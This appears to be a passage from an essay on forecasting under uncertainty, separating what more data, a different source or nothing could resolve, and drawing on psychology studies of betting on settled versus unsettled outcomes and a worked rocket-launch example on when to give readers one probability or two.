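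In that example, a hidden fair coin determines every answer to one kind of question. The training data contains only a second kind, whose answers are independent coin flips. All the uncertainty about the first kind is epistemic by the standard measure, because anyone who saw the hidden coin would have none. More training data of the second kind doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but a single answer to a question of the first kind removes it. If one training example in 1,000 were of the first kind, a model would need roughly 1,000 examples before its uncertainty fell much.

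Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: what more of the same data would remove, what only a different source would remove, and what would remain even if the hidden state were known. Uncertainty about the rocket's test result is the second kind. A developer could add a million old launches to the training data and the forecast would still be 0.62, but one call to the company could reveal whether the rocket passed. Anyone who takes "reducible" to mean "reducible with more training data" would spend money on data that doesn't improve this forecast.

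Which questions are worth asking also depends on what the forecaster has already been told. Young gives a case that amounts to two hidden coins and a note stating whether they match. Reading the note leaves the forecast for the second coin at one half, but it makes the first coin worth looking at, because the forecaster can then work out the second. Without the note, seeing the first coin would give no information about the second.

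These criticisms are more serious for a report of "0.62, of which 0.118 is reducible" than for the two-part report. The two-part report names the hidden fact, so the reader can judge whether anyone knows it and how hard it would be to ask.

### Dice that have already landed

People seem to care whether an event is settled, even when the odds are the same. In a 1970 experiment by Myron Rothbart and Mark Snyder, people bet on a die either before rolling it or after rolling it but before seeing the result. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) reports that those who guessed before the roll were more confident and bet significantly more money. In 1990 Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen found the same preference for guessing before the event with a die, the sex of a child and a football match. Most of their subjects thought a correct guess would be more satisfying, and a wrong one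 less uncomfortable, if they made it beforehand.

Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a choice between guessing whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, with $5 for a right answer. 67% chose tomorrow. Heath and Tversky argue that people dislike betting when they lack knowable information, partly because they expect more blame for being wrong.

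Guttel and Harel (2008), in *Uncertainty Revisited*, called this literature robust and drew lessons from it for the law. Robinson, Pendle and colleagues (2009) cast some doubt on the finding in *Guessing imagined and live chance events*. The 99 adults who only imagined throwing a die showed the usual preference for guessing before the throw, but with real dice, children, 15-year-olds and a group of 17 adults preferred to guess afterwards. That adult group is very small, but the reversal suggests that some earlier results reflected how people imagine they would feel.

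In *Agency Affects Adults', But Not Children's, Guessing Preferences*, Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011) varied who controlled the outcome. Someone picked one of five identical-looking pens and drew a circle out of sight, and participants guessed its colour. When they picked the pen themselves, 79 of 124 adults chose to guess beforehand. When the experimenter picked it and drew the circle, they showed no significant preference. This fits the idea that people fear blame only for outcomes they helped bring about.

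Young children make a mistake that matters more for forecasting. In an earlier experiment that Harris and colleagues describe, children had to catch an object that would come through one of two doors. Before chance had decided which door, 87% put a mat under both. Once the object was behind a door but out of sight, only 43% of five- and six-year-olds did. The rest seem to have imagined where it was and acted as if they knew, like a forecaster who assumes that the rocket passed and reports 0.9.

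### "Sure" and "chance"

English has different words for the two kinds of uncertainty, though speakers use them loosely. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times*. Writers and speakers used words such as "chance" and "likely" for 71% of future events, but only 45% of past events and 46% of current ones. For the rest they used "sure", "confident" or "certain".

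The same researchers had 154 students choose between "I am __% sure" and "I think there is a __% chance" for a range of events, and separately rate how knowable and how random each event was. Students chose "sure" more often for events they considered knowable, but each additional point on the seven-point scale made that choice only about three percentage points more likely. They filled in 75% on average when they chose "sure" and 53% when they chose "chance".

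"60% sure that it passed, and a 90% chance of success if it did" is natural English, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on the wording to convey that the test is over. Some readers will miss the hint, and others may take "sure" to mean a high probability. It is safer to write that the company has already run the test, especially when the forecaster is a language model, because language models' expressions of confidence are a poor guide. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note that the models are often overconfident even when their accuracy is questionable.

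### Whether readers should get one number

Many users would rather have only the 62%, and that is all someone needs if they have to bet immediately. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is forced. The extra numbers also give readers more to get wrong, since someone in a hurry may remember only the 90% or read the 60% as the probability of a successful launch.

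A reader who understands the numbers may still react badly to them. In a well-known problem from Daniel Ellsberg, one box holds 50 red and 50 green balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. People can choose which colour to bet on, so the unknown box is no worse, but most prefer the known one. A launch described as "0.9 or 0.2, depending on a test you haven't seen" resembles the unknown box, and an owner might reject it in favour of a launch described as a plain 0.62, which is no better. None of these experiments gave people a two-part forecast, so we can only guess how often readers would misuse one.

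The owner's figures give an idea of how often would be too often. Suppose asking for the test result is free. An owner who sees only 0.62 and doesn't know about the test declines and makes nothing. One who reads the two-part report correctly asks first and makes $12 million on average, while one who mistakes 90% for the forecast launches without asking and loses $8 million on average. If a fraction m of owners misread the report in that way, the average gain from including the parts is

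12(1 − m) − 8m = 12 − 20m

which is positive unless more than 60% of them misread it. If the company refuses to disclose the result and the owner can't wait, the $12 million disappears from the calculation but the $8 million doesn't, and the single number is the better report.
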